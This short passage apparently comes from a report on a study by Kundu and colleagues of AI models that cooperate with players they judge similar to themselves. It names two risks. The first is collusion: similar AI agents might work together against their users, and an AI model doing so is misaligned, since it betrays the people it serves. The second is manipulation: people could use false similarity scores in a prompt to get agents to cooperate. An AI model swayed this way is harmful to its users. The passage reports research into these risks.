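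Models that cooperate with players similar to themselves could also be easy to exploit, because a player who wanted to defect would only need to convince the model that they were alike. In this study, a similarity score in the prompt was often enough to do that. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false scores to manipulate AI agents, and that agents that really are similar might work together against their users.
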